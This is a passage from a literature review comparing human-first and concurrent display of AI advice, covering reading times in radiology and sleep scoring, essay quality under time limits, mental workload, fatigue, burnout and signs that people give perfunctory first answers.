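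Requiring a first answer made almost no difference to the mean time per image, although the researchers had expected it to slow people down substantially. The means were 189 seconds with concurrent display and 191 in the human-first order, or about 19 images an hour in both groups. The medians were 152 and 139 seconds, but the paper does not label them by group. The 152 seems to be the concurrent median, because the paper usually gives the concurrent figure first and the 152 has the smaller standard error, as one would expect for the larger group. If so, the median time was 13 seconds shorter in the human-first order.

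A small sample is the first of the researchers' explanations, and the strongest. The standard errors of the two means are 22 and 36 seconds, so the standard error of the difference is

√(22² + 36²) ≈ 42 seconds

and an approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −81 to 85 seconds. The human-first order could have added 45% to the reading time, or cut it by 43%, and the experiment might still have produced these averages. Even the 73 seconds that Hsu and colleagues measured on CT falls inside the interval. The fastest radiologist averaged just over a minute per image and the slowest more than six. In a group of eight, replacing one average reader with one that slow would raise the group's mean by about 20 seconds.

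The concurrent group gave the AI an average of 4.2 out of 7 when asked whether it had made them faster, and the human-first group gave it 2.5 (p = 0.05). These ratings could differ even though the groups took equal time, because the question was about the AI. Advice that arrives after a radiologist has finished reading an image can't speed up that reading and can only add time.

The human-first group also found the AI useful on fewer images, 17% compared with 36%, though that difference could be due to chance. The gap was under 10 percentage points on the first five images and about 30 on the last five. Perhaps the human-first readers gradually learned that the AI's advice seldom changed their answers.

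Fogliato and colleagues also suggest that the concurrent group considered the AI's advice more carefully, which would have used up some of the time it saved them. They base this on how often radiologists wanted a colleague's opinion on a finding that the AI had not flagged, which was 11% of the time in the concurrent group and 6% in the human-first group. For findings that needed urgent care, the figures were 22% and 9%. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is weak because the standard errors are as large as 7 points.

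Their third explanation is that the human-first group was dissatisfied because switching back to a finished case takes effort. On its own, that effort should have made those radiologists slower, but they seem to have avoided most of it by not going back. They often spent only a short time on the AI output, and they changed only about one answer for every four or five images. Of their 70 changes, 47 added a finding that the AI had flagged and 18 removed one that it had not.

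The human-first radiologists revised 5% of the answers on which they had first disagreed with the AI. The AI was more accurate overall, at 94% against 90% for their final answers, so many of those disagreements probably deserved a second look. The equal times may be partly due to radiologists skipping that check. Careless first answers would also have lowered the human-first group's average time, and they can't be detected from total time alone.

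### Sleep recordings

Going back over a case took far longer in the experiment reported in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025). Eight professional scorers searched sleep recordings for arousals, brief disturbances of sleep that show up in the brain's electrical activity. They saw the AI's suggestions either from the start or after scoring the recording by hand, with or without explanations.

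Without explanations, the median session took 18 minutes when the AI output came first and 38 minutes when it came after manual scoring. With explanations, the medians were 36 and 66 minutes. Kraft and colleagues attribute the difference to scorers either revisiting the events the AI had flagged or going through the whole recording again. If the longer times cover only this review, the time spent on manual scoring must be added to them.

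The comparison has other weaknesses. The recordings differed between conditions, and some may have been harder than others. The sessions where the AI came second also took place earlier in the study, so the scorers had more practice by the time they saw the AI's suggestions from the start. Kraft and colleagues expect practice and a better interface to shrink the gap.

One scorer finished a session with concurrent display in five minutes by looking only at the events the AI had marked. The software allowed a full reading, but this scorer had in effect switched to an AI-first workflow. Such shortcuts make concurrent display look faster than it would be if everyone did the whole task.

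Six of the eight scorers preferred to have the AI from the start. But their counts of arousals were closer to the clinical standard when they got the AI only after scoring on their own, and undercounting was about 24 percentage points lower. The AI was trained on the same standard, so part of the improvement may just be agreement with its training data.

### Comparisons without a clock

Two other medical studies varied the order but did not report how long people took. They are still useful for understanding what people do with the AI's advice after committing to an answer.

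In *Impact of Data Presentation on Physician Performance Utilizing Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (Barinov, Jairaj and colleagues, 2018), three radiologists assessed 500 breast ultrasound cases with and without software that rated how suspicious each lesion was. Their average area under the ROC curve was 0.75 unaided, 0.78 when they saw the rating after giving a first answer and 0.82 when they saw it from the start. The readings that showed the rating from the start always came last, at least four weeks after the others, so familiarity with the software may have improved those results. The lead author worked for Koios Medical, a company in this field.

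Barinov and colleagues distinguish between detection and diagnostic software, a distinction that may help explain why CT readings take so much longer in the human-first order. Detection software marks places on the scan, and a radiologist who has finished searching must go back and look at each one. Diagnostic software provides an assessment of a lesion the radiologist has already judged, which they can read at a glance and easily dismiss.

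They also mention that earlier researchers preferred the human-first design because it takes less time and money. This is true for a study, since one session provides both an unaided and an aided reading of every case. A hospital doesn't get this saving because it has no use for the unaided reading as data.

*Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) reports two studies with simulated AI. Twelve radiologists read 240 knee MRI scans with an AI that was right 80% of the time, and 44 cardiology residents and specialists read 20 electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) with one that was right 70% of the time. The paper's "AI-first" condition counts as concurrent display here because the AI's diagnosis appeared alongside the case.

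Concurrent display led to more accurate diagnoses in both studies. The difference was large for the ECGs, at 82% to 83% against 63% to 68% without explanations. For the knee scans, the two orders were about equally accurate without explanations. The advantage came from cases in which the AI also showed a map of the regions it had relied on. In those cases, the human-first readers' accuracy fell to between 73% and 80%. In the ECG study, the AI was right on all of the first five cases, which may have led the concurrent group to trust it.

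The human-first group in the ECG study also had more to do. They gave a diagnosis in their own words, could revise it after seeing the AI's, and gave a final answer after reading an explanation. The concurrent group had only two such stages. The AI changed about 3 in 20 decisions in this study and about 1 in 20 in the knee study. Cabitza and colleagues still recommend the human-first order when a service first introduces AI and at regular intervals afterwards, to check whether staff are losing skill or relying too much on the software.

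### Writing and labelling

When people have a fixed amount of time, any drawback of working alone before using AI shows up in the quality of their work. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to act as city councillors. They had to decide whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water pollution it had caused, and write an essay defending the decision. They had seven documents of varying reliability and either 10 or 30 minutes. In a pilot without a time limit, people took an average of 20 minutes.

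Some participants had a chatbot based on GPT-4o the whole time, some only for the first third, some only for the last third, and some not at all. The last-third condition resembles the human-first order, although no one had to submit a separate first answer. Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to the documents and judgments of their reliability, and lost points for errors, repetition and invented facts.

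| Access to the chatbot | Mean essay score, 10 minutes | Mean essay score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 |

When people had 10 minutes to work, those who had to start alone scored about half as high as those who had the chatbot throughout, a statistically significant difference. The people who started alone had the chatbot for just over three minutes at the end, and added an average of 0.68 arguments to their essays in that time. About 38% of them said they couldn't use it effectively. They also scored lower than people with no chatbot, though that difference could be due to chance.

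With 30 minutes, the ranking of the groups reversed. No two groups' essay scores differed significantly at that length, but the effect of access clearly depended on the time limit (p < 0.001 for the interaction). If scores rose in a straight line between the two limits, people who started alone would score as well as those with continuous access at about 22 minutes. This is only a rough guide, because no one tested the times in between. It suggests that the human-first order lowers scores a little when people have about as long as they would naturally take, and a lot when they have half that.

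Zhi and colleagues cite two earlier experiments that also favoured later access. Qin and colleagues found that writers had more original ideas when they used a language model only in the second half of the time than when they used it throughout. Kumar and colleagues found that students learned more mathematics from a model's explanations if they had tried the problems first. Neither result shows how many minutes a first attempt adds.

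People who must decide before seeing the AI's answer can also lose the time that seeing it early would have saved. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) reports that people took a mean of 146 seconds to label a video when the AI had already suggested labels and 190 seconds when it had not. Someone who had to label each video before seeing the suggestions would lose most of that 44-second saving and would then have to check the suggestions.

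In other labelling tasks, AI suggestions save no time, so there is no saving to lose by deciding first. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that annotators were no faster with suggestions from GPT-4 or Llama than without them. Annotators who saw suggestions also had to answer one short question about the quality of each, which may explain why some of them were slower. On tasks this short, one extra question can noticeably affect the time taken, and recording a first answer is at least as much work. Both studies compared AI with no AI, so neither measured the effect of order directly.

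### Why the gaps differ so much

The percentages vary far more than the number of seconds. The table includes three of the CT studies for comparison.

| Experiment | Concurrent display | Added by human-first order | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fogliato and colleagues, X-rays | 189 s | 2 s | 1% |
| Everett and colleagues, all physicians | 631 s | 57 s | 9% |
| Everett and colleagues, without the six | 631 s | 92 s | 15% |
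| Beyer and colleagues, chest CT | 274 s | 63 s | 23% |
| Hsu and colleagues, chest CT | 124 s | 73 s | 59% |
| Matsumoto and colleagues, chest CT | 132 s | 78 s | 59% |
| Kraft and colleagues, no explanations | 18 min | 20 min | 111% |

Much of the variation comes from the length of the task. The human-first order added about a minute for physicians working on written cases and for radiologists reading chest CTs. That is 9% of a ten-minute case but about half of a two-minute scan. A service would therefore do better to start from the seconds added than from a percentage measured on another kind of work. Even the seconds are a poor guide for work like sleep scoring, where checking the AI's suggestions can mean going through hours of data again.

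The amount people have to write also matters, but mainly when they have to write it twice. The physicians had to write out their diagnoses and evidence in either order, and the human-first group could keep its first answer as the final one. The veterinary radiologists' form defaulted to "no" for every finding, and they marked about 14% as present, or four or five per image, so their first answer took a few clicks. They didn't have to re-enter it. A system that asked for the first answer on a separate form would add more time than either of these setups.

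The added time also depends on how long people look at the AI output after answering. The veterinary radiologists disagreed with the AI on about four findings per image and mostly moved on. If they had spent ten seconds on each disagreement, the human-first order would have added about 40 seconds per image, or 21%.

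## Mental workload, fatigue and time pressure

In short experiments, people who have to think before they see the AI's answer rate the work about as hard as people who see it immediately do. But they do worse than the second group when they have to hurry, because they can't save time by taking the AI's answer. It is not known whether thinking first is more tiring over a whole shift.

### Answering first, waiting or asking

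The meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, in which people followed wrong advice 64% or 48% of the time, tested three ways of making them think first. In the first, participants made their own decision before seeing the AI's suggestion. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion while a message said the AI was processing the image. In the third, they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button. Two comparison designs showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one of these also showed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. Another group worked without AI.

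When the AI was wrong, participants who saw its suggestion immediately picked the right ingredient 8% of the time. The rate was 27% under the three think-first designs and 49% with no AI, so the think-first designs undid a little under half of the harm from bad advice. Across all questions, including those the AI got right, accuracy was similar, at 57% with the think-first designs and 56% with the immediate designs.

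Buçinca and colleagues asked participants to rate the task's difficulty from 1 to 5 after each block of questions. The average was 2.84 under the think-first designs, 2.86 when the AI's suggestion came immediately and 3.66 with no AI. The 2.84 pools three designs, only one of which required people to answer before seeing the suggestion. The researchers found no significant differences among the three on any rating, but with fewer than about 50 people in each, they could easily have missed a modest one. A lower rating from the people who answered first would be odd, since they did everything the no-AI group did and then read the advice as well. Seeing the suggestion afterwards may have settled their doubts.

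Participants found the think-first designs significantly more complex (2.95 against 2.64). They also trusted the AI a little less (3.72 against 3.91) and were a little less keen to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78), but both of these differences could be due to chance.

This experiment's evidence for a trade-off between catching the AI's errors and having a system that people like is mostly correlational, though researchers often cite it as proof. Participants who more often found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong tended to rate the task as harder and to trust and like the system less. A careful participant would probably find the task harder and catch more errors under any design, so the correlations don't show that the designs caused the discomfort. Later papers sometimes overstate the finding. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*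 (2026) reports that people often perceived the most effective designs as frustrating, complex or cumbersome, but Buçinca and colleagues didn't ask about frustration.

### Need for cognition

Need for cognition is the trait of enjoying effortful thought. People with a high need for cognition seek out and work through more information, while those with a low need rely more on shortcuts, such as the authority of a source. Buçinca and colleagues measured the trait with four questions and split their participants at the median score.

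| | High need for cognition: immediate advice | High: think-first | Low need for cognition: immediate advice | Low: think-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Also chose the best replacement | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.89 | 3.56 | 3.93 | 3.93 |
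| Would use it often (1 to 5) | 3.75 | 3.44 | 3.73 | 3.86 |

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people high in need for cognition gained most. The difference is clearest when participants had to get both choices right, where only the high group improved significantly. The two groups gained almost equally at finding the ingredient, by 21 and 17 percentage points. The paper reports no direct test of whether the groups differ, and a significant result in only one group doesn't prove that they do.

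The high group followed wrong advice more often to begin with, probably because the low group made more mistakes of its own. When the AI was wrong and its advice came immediately, people in the low group chose a wrong ingredient that the AI had not suggested 38% of the time, compared with 16% in the high group. The high group's greater rate of following wrong advice therefore may not contradict the idea that these people think harder.

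Trust and liking fell significantly in the high group, which gained the most, and hardly changed in the low group. A service therefore can't assume that its most thoughtful staff will welcome a human-first rule.

### Working against a clock

Swaroop and colleagues asked volunteers to act as doctors to sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own set of rules. In one puzzle, brain fog implied low blood pressure, and low blood pressure together with migraine, thirst and bloating called for tranquilizers. Volunteers earned 1 point for the best medicine, half a point for an acceptable one and nothing for a wrong one. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable one 20% and a wrong one 20%. Overreliance here means choosing the medicine the AI recommended when it was not the best one.

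Participants worked with no AI, with concurrent display, human-first, or with a random mixture of the three. Under time pressure, they saw one clock counting down the shift and another counting down a recommended 60 seconds per alien. The second clock turned orange at 10 seconds and red at zero, but participants could continue after that. In the human-first order, the second clock restarted at 20 seconds after they gave their first answer.

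In the first experiment, 159 people each worked four five-minute shifts, alternately with and without the clocks. People who had worked a shift with the clocks kept up the quicker pace after the clocks disappeared, so they were still hurrying in many of the shifts without clocks. For the second experiment, Swaroop and colleagues gave 316 people a single 20-minute shift each, either with or without clocks.

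| | Time per puzzle: concurrent | Time per puzzle: human-first | Added by human-first | Mean score (concurrent, human-first) | Overreliance (concurrent, human-first) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, no clocks | 48 s | 65 s | 17 s (35%) | 0.74, 0.75 | 51%, 37% |
| Experiment 1, clocks | 39 s | 56 s | 17 s (44%) | 0.72, 0.75 | 56%, 42% |
| Experiment 2, no clocks | 76 s | 79 s | 3 s (4%) | 0.77, 0.79 | 41%, 36% |
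| Experiment 2, clocks | 41 s | 55 s | 14 s (34%) | 0.74, 0.76 | 59%, 44% |

In the second experiment, the human-first and concurrent groups took about the same time without clocks. With clocks, the human-first group was significantly slower. At these speeds, it would finish 22 puzzles in a shift and the concurrent group would finish 29. The concurrent group also followed bad advice significantly more often. Scores stayed close in both cases.

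Both groups sped up under time pressure, but the concurrent group cut 35 seconds per puzzle and the human-first group 24. With concurrent display, someone in a hurry can skip most of the reasoning and take the AI's answer, and the rise in overreliance from 41% to 59% suggests that many people did. People who have to answer first can't do this because they haven't seen the advice yet. Under time pressure, people with no AI needed 44 seconds per puzzle. The human-first group took 55 seconds, roughly the same 44 plus 11 for reading the advice and deciding whether to revise. Answering first therefore takes at least as long as working without AI, at least for people who make an honest attempt at the first answer.

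Recording a first answer also takes time, even under time pressure. Even if a deadline shortened the task without changing the difference in seconds, that difference would be a larger share of the total time, as in the first experiment.

However, the evidence that a deadline widens the gap in seconds is weak. The standard errors for the groups without clocks were 6 and 5 seconds, which gives an approximate 95% confidence interval of −12 to 18 seconds for their difference. That interval includes 14 seconds, so the change from 3 seconds to 14 could be due to chance. The first experiment showed no change.

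Without clocks, people who got the random mixture took 60 seconds on puzzles with concurrent display and 95 seconds on human-first puzzles. With clocks, they took 43 and 66 seconds. Those without clocks also followed bad advice shown at the start more often than people who always saw advice at the start, which Swaroop and colleagues call a scarcity effect. Perhaps they welcomed a shortcut after solving several puzzles alone. A service that requires a first answer on only some cases may therefore see a larger difference between the two kinds of case than it would find by comparing the two orders when each is used throughout.

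The recommended durations may have inflated the human-first times, because they were 80 seconds in all for that order and 60 seconds for concurrent display. In a clinic with a fixed queue, staff would not get the extra 20 seconds, so either the first look or the revision would have to be shorter. Cao and colleagues, whose work Swaroop and colleagues discuss, shortened these two stages separately. Less time before the first answer had no consistent effect on how much people relied on the AI, but less time for the revision usually made them rely on it less. A rushed human-first worker may therefore keep a wrong first answer when the AI has the right one.

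People who often followed bad advice in the first ten minutes tended to do so in the next ten, which is why Swaroop and colleagues suggest adapting the order to the user. Need for cognition predicted this habit only weakly (p = 0.10, and only without clocks). The researchers think this may be because the puzzles were enough like a game to engage everyone.

Even the easiest logic puzzles may also take more effort than the easiest familiar work. Nobody can solve a logic puzzle at a glance, whereas an experienced radiologist may recognise an obvious fracture almost immediately, so having to record that judgement before seeing the AI output adds little work.

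In hospitals, the time pressure comes from the list of waiting cases. *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* reports a survey of 35 radiologists in the south of France, 80% of whom read more than 20 CT scans in a four-hour shift, which leaves less than 12 minutes per scan. If 20 scans each took 73 seconds longer, the difference Hsu and colleagues measured for lung nodules, they would add about 24 minutes, a tenth of the shift. Without more staff, radiologists would have to take that time from other cases or from breaks. Reading faster to make up the time could lead to more missed findings, since the oncology imaging paper cites an estimate that doubling the rate of examinations raises the risk of overlooking something by 25%.

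### Felt effort and measured time

Staff opinion is a poor guide to how long a given order of work takes, because people misjudge how much time AI saves them. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, tested this on 24 short tasks, from adding 27 and 56 to writing a five-sentence product review. One sample of 600 people predicted the time and effort the tasks would take with and without AI. Another sample of 1,001 did the tasks, either alone or with a GPT-4o chatbot.

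People expected the chatbot to save 55.7 seconds per task. It saved 7.5 seconds, and that saving could be due to chance. They predicted their unaided time well, at 99 seconds against an actual 93.7, but they expected to need only 43.3 seconds with the chatbot and took 86.2. Writing the prompt alone took 48.7 seconds. On the easier tasks, people were 10 seconds slower with the chatbot than without it.

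People overestimated how much effort the chatbot would save. On a seven-point scale based on the NASA-TLX, they expected it to save 0.90 points, but it saved 0.62. They judged the effort of working with AI correctly but overestimated the effort of working alone, predicting 2.66 when the actual score was 2.36. Staff who must answer before seeing AI output may therefore dread that step more than the work justifies.

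Experience with AI didn't correct the error about time. In another study by Yu and colleagues, people who had just done two tasks with the chatbot chose it for 44.5% of later easy tasks, while people who had just worked alone chose it for 27.7%. The chatbot group was also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster, although on average it was.

These figures don't carry over directly to medical imaging, where marks appear on a scan without a typed prompt. Yu and colleagues also didn't test the order of work, because they compared AI with no AI. The figures are still a reason to measure how long a human-first rule takes before believing complaints about it. Among the veterinary radiologists, the human-first group also rated the AI lower for speed, although both groups took equally long.

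Work can also take longer without feeling harder. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, had 375 people in Germany estimate how likely it was that each of four strangers earned more than the median income, given 20 facts such as age and education. One group saw the AI's estimate and took 41 seconds per stranger. Another got no estimate but could click to see the AI's evidence for and against a high income, and took 52 seconds. The difference was significant, but the two groups' NASA-TLX workload scores were nearly identical. Over four strangers, the extra time came to about 42 seconds, and Kornowicz thinks the time differences may have been too small to feel demanding. The experiment doesn't test the human-first order, because the people who could call up evidence did not have to record a first answer.

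There is less evidence from clinicians. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) reviews 21 studies, covering 2,885 health professionals, that measured workload or burnout with validated questionnaires. Software that drafts notes from a recorded consultation reduced effort and perceived time pressure. Results for imaging AI and decision support were mixed, with some increases in workload, and the reviewers rated the certainty of that evidence as very low. They looked for studies comparing work with and without AI, so the review can't show whether clinicians find it more demanding to answer before or after seeing the output.

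### Fatigue over a long session

Nobody appears to have directly compared fatigue under human-first and concurrent work. Short experiments can't fill this gap. Kornowicz's participants made four estimates, Swaroop's worked for 20 minutes, and the physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues took part for an hour.

Deciding before seeing AI output could increase or reduce fatigue. Human-first readers have to search every case in full, without marks to guide them, which might tire them sooner. But concurrent readers spend the session checking the software's output, and Gong and colleagues cite research suggesting that people also find sustained monitoring hard.

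The closest evidence is indirect and comes from long sessions of unaided reading, since anyone who gives a genuine first answer is reading without AI. *Fatigue in radiology* describes an experiment by Krupinski and colleagues in which 40 radiologists and residents looked for fractures in 60 cases, once before a day of clinical work and once after. After work, they reported more fatigue and eye strain, and their accuracy, measured as the area under the ROC curve, fell from 0.885 to 0.852. According to *Human Factors and Human-Computer Considerations in Teleradiology and Telepathology*, eye tracking on some of the images showed that after work, readers spent longer on each reading and took longer to look at the fracture. If this holds in routine work, first answers will be slower and less accurate at the end of the day.

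Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, analysed 360 experts' readings of mammograms from 1.07 million women screened in England. In a run of 200 cases read without a break of 20 minutes or more, the experts found as many cancers late in the run as early in it. Their mean time per case fell from 73.7 to 55.1 seconds over the run, and the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, mainly because they raised fewer false alarms.

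In one arm of the trial, two experts read the same batches in opposite orders and both sped up, so easier cases at the end of the run are unlikely to explain the change. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think that readers gradually stop searching sooner and become less willing to call something suspicious. This may have slightly reduced detection in Norway, where *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance* found 0.2 fewer detected cancers per 1,000 women over the first 100 cases, along with 10 fewer false alarms. The study left out cancers that screening had missed, so it couldn't show how the share of cancers found had changed.

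The English readers set their own pace and chose their own breaks, while the readers in Krupinski's experiment took a test after a full day's work. Either difference could explain why performance declined in only one group. The English readers' time per case also fell by 19 seconds simply because they were further into the session, so an experiment comparing orders of work would make one order look faster than it is if it always tested that order last.

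People can tire without becoming less accurate. In *Measuring reader fatigue in the interpretation of screening digital breast tomosynthesis (DBT)*, 23 readers read 40 cases. Their blinks, which lengthen with fatigue, grew by an average of 0.38 milliseconds per case, or about 15 milliseconds over the session, but their accuracy didn't change. A comparison of deciding before and after seeing AI output could therefore miss a difference in strain if it recorded only errors.

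Computer models don't settle the question either. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) divides cases between a person and an AI, assuming that the person tires with every case they handle and not from cases the AI handles. Under that assumption, the human-first order and concurrent display would be equally tiring, because the person handles every case in both. The fatigue curves are also simulated rather than measured in people at work.

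### Burnout among radiologists who use AI

Liu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Burnout*, surveyed 6,726 radiologists in China. They counted someone as burnt out if they scored high on emotional exhaustion or on depersonalization, a detached attitude to patients. After weighting to make the groups comparable, 40.9% of those who regularly used AI were burnt out, compared with 38.6% of the rest. The odds of burnout were 17% higher for radiologists who used AI regularly, and 39% higher for those who used it consistently, than for those who used it rarely or never. The link between AI use and burnout was strongest among radiologists who were reluctant to accept AI.

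A survey at one point in time can't show whether AI use or burnout came first. Before weighting, the AI users read a median of 131 images a day and the others 100, and overworked departments may be quicker to buy AI. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that burnout might drive the use of AI. In *Radiologist burnout*, Parikh and Lexa (2026) compare Liu and colleagues' result with a second Chinese survey, by Fang and colleagues, in which radiologists who had used AI for longer were less burnt out. Parikh and Lexa judge the evidence inconclusive.

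Liu and colleagues' question about how often radiologists used AI to read images did not distinguish between seeing its output before and after deciding. The order might affect how much radiologists have to document their disagreements with the AI. According to Parikh and Lexa, some hospitals keep the AI's findings permanently on the images, and some radiologists now explain in their reports why they overruled a false mark. This slows them down and causes resentment. A human-first system that also stored the radiologist's first answer would create another record to defend, particularly when the AI's output had led the radiologist to abandon a correct answer.

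## Whether people give a real first answer

A human-first rule keeps judgments independent only if people form a judgment before they see the AI output. In experiments, most people seem to do this, even when there is no penalty for a careless first answer. But those experiments last about an hour at most, and nobody appears to have measured how often staff in real workplaces give perfunctory first answers after months under such a rule. In classrooms that use tutoring software, students are meant to try a problem before getting help, but a minority skip the attempt.

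### Four ways the rule fails

People can enter a perfunctory first answer, such as "normal" after three seconds, just to unlock the AI output, or submit a form with its default values unchanged. They can also look at the AI output early, perhaps on another screen, and enter it as their own judgment. Or they can give an honest first answer and then close the case without seriously considering the AI output the service paid for.

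| Failure | Signs in the logs | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Perfunctory first answer | Very short times; accuracy below that of people working without AI; nearly every disagreement settled in the AI's favour | The cases are easy, or the person is an expert who is simply fast |
| Default left unchanged | More default values than in unaided work | The default is correct for most cases |
| Early look at the AI output | AI output opened before the first answer was saved; pasted text; first answers that repeat the AI's mistakes | The text came from the person's own notes; cases that mislead the AI also mislead people |
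| No real second look | Little time spent after the reveal; few revisions | The first answer was right, and the person could see at a glance that the AI was wrong |

Short times are the most obvious sign that people aren't giving a real first answer, but also the easiest to misread. A ten-second cutoff would flag experts answering easy cases as well as people who never looked at the case. *Extending the Hint Factory for the assistance dilemma* (2020), a study of tutoring software, counted a hint request as hasty if it came within 17 seconds, as the quickest quarter of requests did. A cutoff set this way is useful for comparing groups, but it can't show how common haste is, because it always counts a quarter of all requests as hasty.

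Knowing what a person did before answering helps in judging whether the first answer was real. *TutorTrace* (2026), a paper on students learning to program with an AI assistant, points out that a student who spent five minutes debugging and a student who asked again immediately may send identical questions. For a scan, the equivalent record would be whether the radiologist scrolled through all the slices before clicking "normal".

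Accuracy is a better sign if an unaided control group has worked on similar cases. Suppose that people working without AI answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, that guessing would give 50%, and that first answers under the rule are 71% correct. If perfunctory answers are pure guesses, their share is

(80 − 71) / (80 − 50) = 30%

This calculation doesn't work where one answer is nearly always right. In breast screening, someone who entered "normal" for every woman would be right more than 99% of the time and find no cancers. A screening service would have to compare the share of cancers found instead.

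Defaults cause the same difficulty. On the veterinary radiologists' form, all 33 findings were set to "no" at the start, so someone who changed nothing would have matched a typical careful colleague on about 86% of them. A long run of unchanged forms would be stronger evidence that someone wasn't giving real answers, since a typical colleague marked several findings per image.

Timestamps can reveal that someone looked at the AI output early only if they viewed it in the system that records the times. Otherwise, the best evidence is how often first answers repeat the AI's mistakes. If staff working without AI make the same error in 10% of the cases the AI gets wrong, but first answers under the rule repeat the error in 30%, some people have probably looked early. The comparison with unaided staff is essential because a radiologist can independently make the same mistake as the software, such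 as taking a blood vessel for a nodule.

An observer can catch early looks that logs don't record. Radiologists are supposed to read a mammogram before viewing second-reader CAD. In *Actual versus intended use of CAD systems in the clinical environment*, Zheng, Chough and colleagues (2006) noted that it was unclear whether busy radiologists did this, and observed ten experienced radiologists during routine reading of 635 mammography examinations. There appears to be no comparable field study with current AI.

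People can also use a different AI to write their first answer. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) treated pasted text as the main sign that people captioning pictures had used an outside tool. They cite an estimate by Veselovsky and colleagues that about 30% of online workers used a language model for a summarising task, and that restricting copy and paste could halve this. In a hospital, though, pasted text may well come from a standard report template.

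When people seldom revise their answers, as with the veterinary radiologists, it is hard to tell whether they considered the AI output. AuntMinnie's *Why are correct CAD marks ignored?* reports a similar problem in CADET II, a trial of CAD in breast screening. Among 201 women with cancer, the reader using CAD recalled 160 for further tests but did not recall 16 others whose cancers the software had marked correctly. Fiona Gilbert and colleagues compared these decisions with the number of marks and the size and type of the cancers, and found no obvious pattern. The readers may have examined the marked areas and judged them harmless, or barely looked at them.

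Even a normal amount of time on a case doesn't prove that someone was paying attention. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, had 42 students search images of circuit boards for defects, either alone or after a robot had supposedly marked the defects it found. The images were blurred except in a small square around the mouse pointer, so the researchers could record which parts each student uncovered. Both groups spent about the same time and uncovered about the same area. But of five defects that the robot missed near the end, students working after the robot found 3.3 on average, while those working alone found 4.2. The researchers suggest that the students working after the robot kept searching but thought less about what they saw. The robot's marks were visible from the start, so this was not a human-first task, but a tired person asked for a first answer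 could also look through a case without thinking much about it.

### How perfunctory answers distort the measured cost

Suppose a real first answer takes 60 seconds, a perfunctory one takes 5, and 30% of first answers are perfunctory. The average is then

0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 5 = 43.5 seconds

Perfunctory answers don't reduce the time spent per independent judgment. If everyone followed the rule, first answers would take 100 minutes over 100 cases. With perfunctory answers they would take 72.5 minutes, but the service would get only 70 real judgments, or one for every 62 seconds. A manager who looked only at the average time per case would therefore underestimate the time needed to follow the rule by 27.5%.

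If the perfunctory share rose to 60%, the average would fall to 27 seconds, which might look like staff getting quicker with practice. The median would be just as misleading, because in this example it stays at 60 seconds until half the answers are perfunctory and then drops to 5. A chart of all the times is more useful, because perfunctory answers would probably form a separate cluster at the short end.

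Departures from the instructions may have hidden part of the added time in the trial by Everett and colleagues, where leaving out the six physicians who departed from them raised the measured gap from 57 seconds to 92. The rule also seems to add less time than it should when people skip the second look at their answer after seeing the AI output. First-answer times wouldn't reveal this, because the skipped step comes later.

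### Effort when advice is on its way

People who know that an accurate AI will answer in a moment have a reason not to try themselves. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025) reports an experiment in which 220 people in the United States were asked to sort 50 blurred pictures into 16 categories, such as bear, clock and truck. They chose a category, saw the AI's choice, and could switch to it if it differed. They knew the AI was right 85% of the time. A $5 bonus depended only on whether the final answer was right in one round picked at random, so they had little incentive to take care over their first choice.

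Someone who clicked any category and then always accepted the AI's choice would have been right 85% of the time. The participants instead spent an average of 14.5 seconds on the first answer, about 12 minutes over the 50 pictures, and got 46.8% of them right. Random clicking would have given about 6%. After seeing the AI's choice, they were right 80.9% of the time, so they would have done slightly better by not trying at all. (These figures are for the control group.)

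Most of these first answers must therefore have been real, although an average can hide some careless ones. The study had no group without AI, so we don't know how well people would have done if they hadn't expected advice. Everyone had also agreed to a video call with the researcher at the end, which may have put off people who meant to rush.

*Thinking Twice* (Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske, 2026) included an unaided group and tested 130 participants in the UK on two well-known puzzles that tempt most people into a wrong answer. The 39 people in the human-first group could answer each puzzle alone first or go straight to answering with ChatGPT's help. They gave 77 of the 78 possible first answers.

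Those first answers were correct 38.5% of the time, compared with 33.0% in the control group, which had no AI. Guessing would have given 20%, since each puzzle had five options. The published spread of scores gives an approximate 95% confidence interval of −9 to 20 percentage points for the difference between the groups. There is no sign that people tried less because help was coming, but the experiment could have missed a moderate drop.

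The human-first group also took the second stage seriously. Its members used an average of 1.33 of the prepared ChatGPT prompts, compared with 0.63 in the concurrent group, and 66.7% of their final answers were correct, compared with 48.8%. ChatGPT's answers were always right in this experiment, so the results don't show how people would respond to bad advice. The experiment also used only two puzzles, so it doesn't show whether people would still answer voluntarily on the two-hundredth case.

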